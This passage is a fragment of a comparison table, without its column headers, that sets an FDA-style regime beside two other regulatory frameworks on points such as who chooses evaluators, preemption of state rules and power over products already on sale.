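| Regulator may lower the thresholds | Not applicable | No, may only raise them | Not reported |
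| Companies choose their own evaluators | No, FDA staff review products | Yes, from a licensed list for the largest | Yes, and evaluators certify themselves |
| Power over products already on sale | Yes, but no standard of the FDA's own in force | Yes, through framework rules and emergency orders | Only through a court |
| Preemption of state rules | Yes, with power to update federal ones | Yes, with partial power to update | Yes, with no power to update standards |
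| Practical reach over foreign sellers | Weak | Weak | Not reported |
| Antitrust exemption | No | No | Not reported |
| Expiry date | No | No | Not reported |
| Regular review of competition | No | Among evaluators only | Not reported |
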